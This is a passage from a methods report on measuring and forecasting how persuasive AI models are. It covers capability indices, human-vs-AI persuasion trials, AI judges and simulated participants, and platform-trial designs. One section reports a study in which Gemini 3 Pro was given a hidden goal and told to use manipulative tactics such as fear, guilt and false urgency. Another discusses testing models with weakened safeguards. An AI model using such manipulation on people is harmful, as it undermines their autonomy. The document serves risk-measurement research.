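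Merali used these two slopes to attribute 56% of the progress to compute and 44% to better algorithms. He acknowledges that the split is uncertain. The compute slope is so imprecise that compute could account for anywhere from none to all of the progress. The effects of release date and compute are also hard to separate with 13 models, because compute grew about sixfold a year.

When the models did the analytical tasks alone, a tenfold increase in compute raised their grade by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had, so people with the strongest models handed in worse work, on average, than those models produced alone.

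A capability index can therefore predict a model's output very well and still fail to predict what happens when a person uses that output. This depends on the task, since grades did improve with compute in the translation trial. For persuasion, the equivalent mistake would be to grade models' arguments and assume that higher-graded arguments will change more minds.

### Choosing an index

| Index | Availability | Saturation | Relation to persuasion |
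|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Known for many open models, estimated for most commercial ones | No upper limit | Clear with uniform post-training, uncertain among commercial models |
| Release date | Known for every model | No upper limit | Reflects all kinds of progress but can't separate them |
| Combined benchmark score | Available for most prominent models | Easy tests fill up and need replacing | Can miss large differences between developers |
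| Persuasion-specific test | Researchers have to run it on every model | Simple versions are already full | Closest in principle, but needs checking against human trials |

Compute is a suitable measure of capability in a study of open models because researchers can calculate it from published figures. However, it leaves out most of what a developer does after initial training, which is where the two GPT-4o snapshots differed. Release date reflects post-training, but it doesn't distinguish a small, cheap model from a developer's best one released the same day. With release date as the measure, researchers running a trial over several years could also confuse the effects of better models with the effects of changes in the public.

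Benchmarks are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and scientific knowledge. Individual benchmarks soon stop distinguishing between strong models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best scores rose from 54% to 93% between June 2024 and December 2025. A score that combines several benchmarks avoids this problem by adding harder tests as models approach the maximum score on older ones, but it still measures general ability.

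*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments in which general ability was a poor guide to persuasion. They tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, when it came out that July. But it was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments. In the second, conversations with Grok 4 raised the share of people who took the chatbot's side by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

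The ranking also depended on the instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le used the fact-based prompt that had worked best in the *Levers* study. The prompt made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models when given simple instructions to persuade, but the least persuasive when given the fact-based prompt. A line fitted to results from models that all had the same prompt therefore depends on that prompt as well as on the models.

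A persuasion-specific test would measure something closer to the outcome, but its scores can also reach a ceiling, as the score for coherent, on-topic messages shows. The best approach for now is to name one capability index in the protocol, report the slope for a second as a check, and publish every model's effect so that others can refit the line when a better index appears. Choosing the index after seeing the results would make the fit look better than it is, because with only a dozen models, some index will correlate with the effects by chance.

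### Beyond the tested range

Forecasts become less certain as they move away from the data. In the *Levers* study, the slope for all models has a standard error of 0.27 points per tenfold increase. For a model seven tenfold increases from the middle of the data, that alone contributes a standard error of 1.9 points, even if the line stays straight.

Merali's translation paper projects the gains from models with 10³⁰ operations of compute, about a hundred thousand times as much as the largest models in the trial, which had roughly 10²⁵. It then applies the same pattern to call centres and office writing to estimate that AI will raise US productivity by 6.9% over ten years. However, the slope for time saved was about half as steep in Merali's second trial, so a slope measured on one kind of task may not hold for another.

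The outcome scale can also distort the relationship between capability and effect size. Suppose half the participants start at 50 out of 100 and the other half at 90. A model able to move everyone by 8 points has an average effect of 8. A model twice as strong moves the first half by 16, but the second half can move only 10, so the average effect is 13, an increase of only 63%. A reader might conclude that persuasion was levelling off, when in fact half the participants had reached the top of the scale.

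Hackenburg and colleagues reduced this problem in their first experiment by choosing ten issues with moderate public support. Researchers can also report separate results for people who start out opposed, since they have the most room to move. In the *Levers* study, the average condition moved these people by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. There may also be a psychological ceiling if some people won't change their minds however good the argument is. Only trials with stronger models could locate it.

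Errors in the index make the slope look too flat. The compute figures for the GPT models and Grok 3 are outside estimates, and the figure for GPT-4.5 rests on reports from industry insiders that it took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. If such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, the slope among the developers' models would shrink by about a tenth, and if they are wrong by a factor of three, by a little over a quarter. Neither error is nearly large enough to reduce the slope from 1.83 to 0.32, which supports the view that post-training accounts for most of the difference.

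### Would the 2025 line have predicted 2026?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinion by about 13 to 14 points. At first sight, this fits the line, which predicts 12.2 points for a tenfold increase in compute, and the result is well inside the prediction interval.

The agreement may be a coincidence, because outsiders can only guess how much compute the newer models used, and because the setting had changed. All the AI systems had fact-based instructions, conversations lasted longer, and people argued about ten issues that champion debaters had picked as the easiest to argue persuasively. Each of these changes could have raised the effect even if the models had not improved.

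Testing the same model in both studies can separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of a new setting. Suppose the same snapshot of GPT-4o has an effect of 8.6 points in the old setting and 11 in the new one, where a newer model has an effect of 13.5. The newer model's effect is 4.9 points larger than GPT-4o's in the old setting. If the new setting adds the same amount to every effect, 2.4 of those points come from the setting and 2.5 from the model. If it multiplies effects instead, the newer model's gain on the old scale is about 2.0 points. One shared model isn't enough to tell which is right, so it is better to have at least two of different strength.

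The model shared between studies has to be identical in each. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was in all three *Levers* experiments and had effects of 8.43, 8.45 and 8.62 points, so it is a steady reference. The 2026 study lists one of its models as ChatGPT-4o, which doesn't identify a snapshot. Choosing the wrong snapshot would throw off the comparison between studies by about 3 points, as much as the improvement the comparison is supposed to measure.

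In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, progress between model versions looks larger when it is measured against a link, a model tested in both experiments. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 had an effect of 15.9 percentage points in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 16.7 in November. But in the second experiment the models always argued against the participant's existing view, and the effect of Grok 4, the link, fell from 12.7 to 10.7. Claude's lead over Grok therefore grew from 3.2 points to 6.0, and GPT went from 1.0 point behind Grok with GPT-4.1 to 3.8 ahead with GPT-5. The standard error of each change relative to Grok is up to 2.6 points, so Claude's gain could be chance and GPT's is borderline. Both comparisons also depend on xAI having served the same version of Grok 4 in August and November.

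## Measuring how the effect arises, and checking new models without new participants

Researchers may be able to forecast the size of the next model's effect by fitting a line that relates effect size to model capability, but they have to assume that the next model will persuade people in the same way. If they know what produces the effect, they can look for that cause in the new model directly. For example, if models persuade mainly by supplying checkable facts, researchers can spend the week of a new model's release counting the facts it supplies, long before they could finish another trial.

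In an invented example, a tested model makes 20 factual claims per conversation and moves opinion by 8 points, and experiments have shown that each doubling of the number of claims adds 2 points. A new model makes 40 claims, so its predicted effect is 10 points. The prediction doesn't depend on the new model's name, developer or training compute.

Checking a new model without new participants depends on three assumptions. First, the claims themselves must change people's minds. If long answers persuade because they look authoritative, putting more claims into an answer of the same length won't make it more persuasive. Second, the new model must also persuade through claims, which a model that befriended people over several weeks might not. Third, people must respond to claims as they did in the experiments, and they may stop doing so once they learn that a chatbot can list many facts in favour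 of any position.

### The contest with expert persuaders

The most detailed evidence on this cause comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants chatted by text with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, an AI that discussed something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The six AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20.

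In the first three experiments, the persuaders tried to change opinions on ten UK policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and canvassers who had each had about 10,000 such conversations over their careers.

| AI compared with | Number of persuaders | AI's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
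| Ordinary people | 132 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | – | 4.2 | 2.8 to 5.5 |

The last two rows come from the second experiment, which tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and restricting the AI. The returning debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them chat with the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance. The researchers also restricted some AI persuaders to the debaters' pace, with a target of 51 words per message and a wait of about 92 seconds. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The difference between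 the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by having Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each try to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude by 21.3p.

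Most of the effect on opinion later disappeared. In September 2026, 2,782 people rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

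### What slowing the AI down established

Participants were randomly assigned to the slowed-down AI, so the restriction on speed and length must have caused its loss of 4.2 points. But the restriction changed several things at once, and the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the loss. The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People also had to wait a minute and a half for each reply, enjoyed the conversation less and found the AI more humanlike.

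The evidence for claims in particular is correlational. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, but nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, and groups that made more of them differed in other ways. Two other results fit the explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their sense that it understood them. In a statistical model that included both claims and words, claims had the stronger link with persuasion.

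One comparison fits less well. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly 3 to fewer than 5. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. In an analysis that pools the first two experiments, the full-speed AI beat the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points. Going from 3 claims to 37 takes 3.6 doublings, so as a rough estimate, each doubling is worth about 1.7 points. At that rate, the slowed-down AI should have beaten the coached debaters by 2.3 points, which is outside the confidence interval. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or the long waits may have made the AI less persuasive for reasons unrelated to claims.

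Researchers could learn more by varying only the suspected cause, the number of claims. They could randomly assign participants to a version of the model that makes 3 claims per conversation or one that makes 12, keeping message length and waiting time constant. At 1.7 points per doubling, the expected difference is 3.4 points, since going from 3 to 12 is two doublings. With 1,000 people per version and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 0.9 points, small enough to detect that difference reliably.

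They would have to check that the model follows the instruction, because models obey such limits only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this by giving each model a new word target every day:

new target = (desired average − share of sample collected × average so far) / (1 − share of sample collected)

If the desired average is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. This brings the overall average to 51, but people who join early get longer messages than people who join late.

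Forecasts for later models also depend on why claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing, or that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't separate these explanations. If a longer list helps by including the right argument, a later model that guesses that argument at once could persuade with very few claims. If people respond only to the list's length, the effect could fade as they get used to chatbots.

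Knowing what causes an effect can also warn researchers that it may shrink. A voice assistant can't speak 294 words in a second, so the text results may overstate what it can do. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 still changed people's minds in spoken conversations, but the group of 24 people was too small to show whether speech weakened the effect.

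### Opinions and actions respond to different things

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that whatever changes opinions also changes behaviour, which the donation result might suggest. The expert study cites this earlier paper as a limit on its own explanation. In two experiments with 14,779 people, AI models tried to persuade UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions with their name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat.

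Telling the models to supply information about the issue changed opinions more than other instructions did, but gave no advantage for signing. In the first experiment, that instruction raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, while the effects on signing were 12 and 13 points respectively. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Information had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies had the largest, at 23.7.

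The researchers also found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between effects on opinion and effects on signing across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment. With only 15 combinations, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The direct comparison of instructions is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

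The most likely explanation is that the conversations affected people differently depending on whether they already supported the petition. Opinions moved mostly among those who didn't, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Someone who already agrees has little use for more facts about the issue and may just need a push to act.

In the donation experiment, the researchers told Claude to explain what a gift would achieve, because this strategy had done well in the petition study. Its success doesn't show that supplying many claims makes people give. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, from emotion to making a concrete plan, so the ratings don't show which one was responsible.

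### When a quick measure can stand in for the real outcome

A surrogate outcome is one that researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about because it is quicker or cheaper to measure. Medical researchers have learned to be careful with surrogates. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting the drugs to save lives, until a randomized trial found that they increased deaths.

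A surrogate is useful for checking new models only if models that raise it more also raise the real outcome more. A correlation among people who talked to one model isn't enough to show this. For example, curious people may ask for more evidence, and so hear more claims, and may also be more willing to change their minds. The number of claims would then predict who changed their mind even if the claims had no effect.

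The relationship between models can be written as an equation:

effect on the outcome = a + b × effect on the surrogate + leftover

Researchers estimate a and b from models they have tested on both measures. The leftover is the part of a model's effect that the surrogate doesn't capture, such as the effect of the model's tone. If the leftover has a standard deviation of 2 points, then even if the team measures the surrogate perfectly, only about 95% of new models will have effects within 4 points of the predicted ones.

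Researchers can check a surrogate by leaving out one model, fitting the equation to the others, and comparing the predicted effect for the omitted model with the measured one. Leaving out the newest model is the most informative test, because the surrogate will be used to predict the effects of later models. If the equation predicts the effects of older models well but not that of the newest, the cause of the effect has probably changed.

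So far, the number of claims looks like a promising surrogate for opinion straight after a conversation but a poor one for signing a petition. Nobody has tested it against opinion several months later. Opinion straight after the conversation is itself a surrogate if the real concern is how people will vote next year, and the fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 shows how much the two can differ.

### Reading a new model's transcripts

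Researchers can calculate several measures from transcripts alone.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim density | An AI system lists the checkable claims in each conversation and counts them | Linked to changes in opinion, but not to signing petitions |
| Accuracy | A second step searches the web to check each claim | False claims persuade about as well as true ones |
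| Refusal rate | Count open refusals and conversations where the model argues the other side | Searching for refusal phrases misses indirect refusals |
| Manipulative cues | An AI judge looks for listed tactics in each message | Judges struggle with borderline cases |

A model's accuracy is a better guide to the harm it might do than to how persuasive it will be. In the expert study, the total number of claims predicted a group's effect better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 versus 0.75). People also barely noticed falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied.

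Indirect refusals are easy to miss. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, asked 15 models to write paragraphs in support of false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused openly, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the claim instead. When it did argue for the false claim, it convinced a simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A team that looked only at its average score would have concluded that it was bad at persuasion, when it had usually corrected the claim rather than argued for it. The 91% may somewhat overstate its ability, because the claims it agreed to defend may have been easier.

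Researchers can send a new model the opening messages that participants wrote in an old trial, but the participants' later messages were replies to the old model. Researchers must therefore either score only the new model's first replies or have another AI system play the participant. Using an AI participant can change how the tested model behaves.

### How often a model manipulates, and how well it works

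*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) measured both the tactics a model used and their results. In nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive and wasn't instructed to manipulate. The control group read cards that also favoured one side.

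An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an outside group. It found at least one in 30.3% of the messages from the model with explicit instructions and in 8.8% of those from the other model.

The explicitly manipulative model sent more than three times as many manipulative messages as the other model, but there was no detectable increase in the number of people who switched sides on policy. Among people who initially opposed the side that the model or cards favoured, about 49% switched after talking to the explicitly manipulative model, 46% after talking to the other model and 31% after reading the cards. The gap between the two models could be due to chance.

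The results varied by subject. The table gives odds ratios for switching sides compared with reading the cards, where 1 means no difference.

| Subject | Told to manipulate | Not told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) |
| Investments | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) |
| Health supplements | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |

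Explicit instructions did make a difference in health, where the model without them did no better than the cards. But the health cards were more persuasive than the others, perhaps because they looked like reviews by ordinary users, and more persuasive cards would make any model look weaker by comparison. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so the study can't show whether the tactics explain the health result.

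People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are also correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

If a new model uses more manipulative cues, that is worth reporting because manipulation can wrong people even when it fails. But on this evidence, the increase is nearly useless for predicting how many people's minds the model will change.

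### AI judges and simulated participants

An AI judge is most reliable when the answer is fairly obvious. The judge in the DeepMind study was correct on about 95% of clear examples of the eight tactics, but agreed with human labellers on only 57% of a set chosen to contain difficult cases. Experts reviewed a few of the difficult cases. They agreed slightly with the judge but no better than chance with lay reviewers, so part of the problem is that people don't share a definition of manipulation. Judges did better at comparing arguments. The one used by Dementaviciute and colleagues picked the same winner as people in 77% of 211 pairs.

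Changing the judge usually affects how models rank less than changing the task does. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests of persuasion, most of them with simulated participants, on the same 15 models. Replacing the judge left two of the three rankings they checked almost unchanged. But the average correlation between rankings from different tests was only 0.25, and zero among the five most advanced models. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. The rankings disagreed partly because capable models refused manipulative tasks, and leaving out open refusals raised the average correlation to 0.34.

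Simulating participants is harder than simulating judges, because simulated participants have to change their opinions as much as real people would. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments on three topics and reported their opinions before and after. Six models then simulated each person from their demographic details and personality traits. Five of the six showed no overall bias in either direction when they were also given the person's starting opinion, but all six failed without it.

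Even with the right starting points, the simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. The simulation also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. That is the worst of these failures for a team comparing persuaders, because without those predictions the simulation can't show which model is more persuasive.

Simulated answers can look realistic and still give the wrong effect. For example, a simulation that matches the control group perfectly but gives the persuaded group the same answers misses the whole effect. Answers that are 10 points too high in both groups still give exactly the right effect. Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small, older models predicted individual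 answers almost as well as ordinary regression, but their errors in the size of the effects were about twice as large (roughly 9 points instead of 4.4).

To make the models' answers more realistic, Li and Ji gave them examples of answers from similar people. This improved the match with individuals but increased the error in the effect in eight of nine comparisons. The errors were largest for behaviour. The models' answers seemed to overstate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs, with a correlation of 0.39 between belief and action, compared with 0.11 among real people. A simulated petition trial would therefore probably miss the gap between opinion and signing that the real trial found.

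The choice of simulator can also change which persuader looks best. Moore and colleagues asked real people for their opinion after every message and found that about half barely changed it, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted partway back. They built a simulated person that tracks several related beliefs and updates them after each message. An AI judge scored it 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary model playing a person. The ordinary model was also too easily moved by a naive persuader, and switching simulators changed the ranking of frontier models. Because the human-likeness scores come from an AI judge, they are weaker evidence than a match with real changes of opinion.

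Simulated partners affect even measures taken from the tested model's own messages. In the DeepMind study, when the model had explicit instructions, 64.5% of its messages to simulated participants contained manipulative cues, compared with 30.3% of its messages to real people. Without explicit instructions, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people converse. The ratio of simulated to real rates differs between the two conditions, so no single correction works for both. A new model with a simulated rate of 40% could have a real rate of about 16% or 19%, even if the old ratios still held.

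### Correcting many cheap scores with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a large number of AI scores with a small number of human ones. The AI scores supply the quantity, and the human scores reveal how wrong they are on average:

estimate = average AI score + average of (human score − AI score) where both exist

In a hypothetical example, an AI judge finds manipulative cues in 30% of 10,000 messages from a new model. People label another 400 messages, chosen at random, and find cues 9 percentage points less often than the judge does on the same 400. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected estimate of 21% and removes the judge's bias, even if that bias is large.

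The method adds more precision when the judge agrees more often with the human labellers. If they disagree on 15% of messages, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, barely below the 2.0 that the 400 human labels would give alone. If they disagree on 5%, it falls to about 1.2, and matching that with human labels alone would take three times as many.

The same method works for opinions, using simulated participants to make the predictions and a small randomized trial to correct them. If r is the correlation between the predicted and real opinions of people with the same starting opinion, the trial needs at best 1 − r² times as many people as it would without the predictions. A trial of 1,000 people could shrink only to 910 if r is 0.3, but to 510 if r is 0.7. Starting opinions already predict most of the variation in final opinions, so a simulation is worth using only if it adds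 information that starting opinions don't provide.

The human scores used for the correction must be collected for the new model. A correction estimated on older models assumes that the judge or simulator makes the same mistakes with the new one, and the new transcripts can't confirm that. For example, if a simulator had been corrected on models that promoted conspiracy theories as instructed, there would have been no reason to expect it to be accurate for GPT-5.2, which argued against those theories. The method therefore reduces the number of new participants a team needs, but not to zero.

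### Testing a model at its strongest

Researchers can use strong elicitation to make a current model behave like the next one. In the *Levers* study, the best combination of prompting and training had about the same effect as a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. A trial can therefore randomly assign participants to either an ordinary version of a model or a strongly elicited one. The ordinary version shows what users encounter today, while the elicited version indicates what a later model might do without special prompting or training, or what a determined campaign could do now.

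The elicited version should have the best known instructions for the outcome being studied, the ability to search for evidence, and weaker safeguards where the researchers can get permission for them. Otherwise a refusal will look like a lack of ability, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers also need to measure whether the elicitation changed the model's effect on people, not only its behaviour. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate made it use far more manipulative tactics, but it did not change more people's minds in the policy conversations.

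After choosing the strongest version, a team needs to test it on new participants to get an unbiased estimate of its effect, because the estimate that led them to choose it tends to be too high. For example, if they try eight strategies that all work equally well and measure each effect with a standard error of 1 point, the highest estimate will exceed the true effect by about 1.4 points on average, just by chance.

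Strong elicitation raises the estimate of what a model can do, but the estimate may still be too low. The researchers may not have found the best method, and thousands of users will keep looking for better ones after the trial ends. The researchers may also have optimised for the wrong outcome. For example, a team that chose the information strategy because it was among the best at changing opinions would have measured an effect of 16.2 points on petition signing, when another prompt for the same models achieved 23.7. A later model may also have abilities that no prompt can bring out of today's models, such as remembering what persuaded a person in dozens of earlier conversations.

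An elicited result can also be too high as a forecast for ordinary users, because the next model may have stricter safeguards or people may be warier by then. A team can use the result to plan for a serious persuasion attempt in the near future, as long as it reports the methods it tried and how much effort it put into them, so that readers can judge how much a better-funded group might add.

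## Adding new models to a running trial

Even with good transcript checks, a team needs some new participants to learn how a new model affects people. It can recruit them into one trial that stays open and adds models as developers release them. A separate trial for each model would require another protocol and control group, and readers would struggle to compare its results with earlier ones. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that reviewers ask for results on another model as if researchers could rerun a trial like a benchmark.

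Adding models to a running trial requires an adaptive design, in which researchers write down in advance how the trial may change as data arrive. *The ORVAC trial*, a paper on a rotavirus vaccine trial, lists typical changes, such as adjusting the sample size, dropping a treatment that isn't working or stopping early. Researchers have to set the rules first because a team that drops models whenever it dislikes the early results can steer the trial towards the finding it wanted. Adaptive trials take more planning, since researchers often need to simulate them to check how often the rules would lead to a wrong conclusion.

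### How medical trials add and drop treatments

A platform trial is an adaptive trial with one continuing protocol and no fixed list of treatments. The best-known example is RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. Its investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient ten days later. They started with four drugs and assigned two patients to usual care for every one assigned to each drug, so that all four comparisons could share a large control group. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) reports that in two years the trial tested 14 treatments in adults and enrolled more than 45,000 patients.

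Treatments entered and left at different times while the rest of the trial continued. Tocilizumab joined in April 2020. By 4 June, the data had effectively ruled out even a modest benefit from hydroxychloroquine, and the investigators stopped assigning patients to it the next day. They closed the dexamethasone arm on 8 June because it had reached its planned 2,000 patients, and on 16 June they announced that the drug reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen.

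REMAP-CAP, a trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, has enrolled more than 13,000 patients since 2016. It groups treatments into domains and can randomly assign the same patient in several domains at once. *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* reports that nearly half the patients have taken part in more than one domain. A persuasion trial could similarly assign each participant a model in one domain and a set of instructions in another, so that every conversation provided data on both. Researchers would have to report results for each combination of model and instructions, because the same instructions can help one model and hinder another, as they did with Claude and GPT-5.

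Medical platform trials sometimes struggle to find treatments to test. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* reports that Precision Promise, a pancreatic cancer trial, attracted only two treatments between 2020 and 2024. A platform trial of AI models would have too many candidates, so it needs a strict rule for which models enter.

### A protocol for AI persuasion

Suppose a team runs a wave of its trial every three months, with 6,000 new participants in each. The protocol might contain these rules.

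| Part of the trial | Rule |
|---|---|
| Control group | 2,000 people per wave chat with the anchor model about a neutral subject |
| Anchor arm | 1,000 people per wave hear arguments from the same unchanged model |
| Entry | Three new models per wave, chosen by a published rule |
| Sample size | 1,000 people per new model, whatever the early results |
| Exit | A model leaves when it reaches 1,000 people, or earlier if its provider changes or withdraws it |

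The anchor should be a model with downloadable weights, so that no company can withdraw it. OpenAI is about to withdraw the GPT-4o snapshot that all three *Levers* experiments used. If the anchor also runs the control conversations, a change in the control group can't come from a change in the chatbot. Control participants discuss a different topic instead of giving up AI, so the trial should avoid the refusals that weakened METR's second study of software developers.

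To choose three new models, the team could take the newest widely available model from each of two developers, following a rotation published in advance. The third could be the model whose transcripts differ most from those of earlier arms, for example in how often it refuses or how many factual claims it makes. If the team picked models by reputation instead, it would learn mostly about models that had already attracted attention.

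The control group is twice the size of the other groups because every model is compared with it. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, each model's effect has a standard error of 0.77 points. Four waves would test 12 new models on 24,000 people. Twelve separate trials with equal groups would need about 32,000 people to be as precise, and would have no anchor arm. The *Levers* study recruited more than 32,000 people, so either sample size is feasible.

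If a shared control group happens to score low in one wave, all the models in that wave will look more persuasive than they are. Comparing new models directly with the anchor avoids this problem, but if the anchor arm happens to score low, every new model will look more persuasive relative to the anchor than it is.

### Why an old control group misleads

When a model joins late, the trial already has control participants from earlier waves. Statisticians call them non-concurrent controls. Concurrent controls are those who join in the same period as the new model's group. Using both could reduce the number of new controls needed, but opinions may have changed between waves.

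| Average opinion | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| First model | 58.0 | 59.5 |
| New model | – | 59.5 |

In this invented example, the first model's group ends 8.0 points above its January control group. By July, opinion in the control group has risen 1.5 points, perhaps because of the news. The new model's group ends 9.5 points above the January control group, so the new model looks more persuasive than the first. Compared with its concurrent control group, though, its effect is 8.0 points, the same as the first model's.

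Pooling equal numbers of January and July controls gives an average of 50.75 and an effect of 8.75, which is still wrong. Adding more January controls would make the estimate look more precise but move it further from the truth. In the simulations in *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2024), simple pooling produced too many false positives when outcomes improved over time, and the problem was worse for treatments that joined later.

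If the first model stays in the trial as an anchor, researchers can use it to estimate the drift:

adjusted January control = January control + (July anchor − January anchor)

Here the adjusted old control is 50.0 + (59.5 − 58.0) = 51.5, the same as the July control. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2021) shows that a standard regression makes this adjustment and then takes a weighted average of the old and new controls. If the control and anchor groups are all the same size, the adjusted old control gets a weight of 25%, and the variance of the estimated control average also falls by 25%. With 1,000 people in every group, the standard error of the new model's effect falls from 0.89 to 0.84 points. Recruiting 14% more people to both the new model's group and its concurrent control would reduce the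 standard error by the same amount.

The adjustment works only if opinions drift by the same amount in every group. Suppose people have grown warier of chatbots, so the anchor group rises only from 58.0 to 58.5 while the control group still rises by 1.5. The adjusted January control is then 50.5, the weighted control average is 51.25, and the new model's effect is estimated at 8.25 instead of 8.0. The error is small because the old data have a small weight, but recruiting more people in the same proportions won't remove it.

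Drift can also differ between groups because of the outcome scale, for example if one group is already near the top. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual regression works with odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen. Suppose the share of people who sign a petition rises from 10% to 20% in the control group and from 30% to 40% in the anchor group. Both shares rise by 10 percentage points, but the odds are multiplied by 2.25 in the control group and by 1.56 in the anchor group, so the regression's assumption of equal drift fails. In the worst of the 2021 simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, the false positive rate exceeded 10% when it should have been 2.5%.

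Giving the anchor its own trend in the regression removes this bias, but then the old controls no longer improve the estimate of the new model's effect. Bofill Roig and colleagues think old controls can still be worth using in small trials, where the gain in precision may outweigh the bias. Most persuasion trials can recruit more people fairly easily, so their main result should use only concurrent controls.

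### What the anchor shows about people

The anchor arm is more useful for detecting changes in the participants or their circumstances. Because its model and instructions stay the same, those are the likely causes of any change in its effect.

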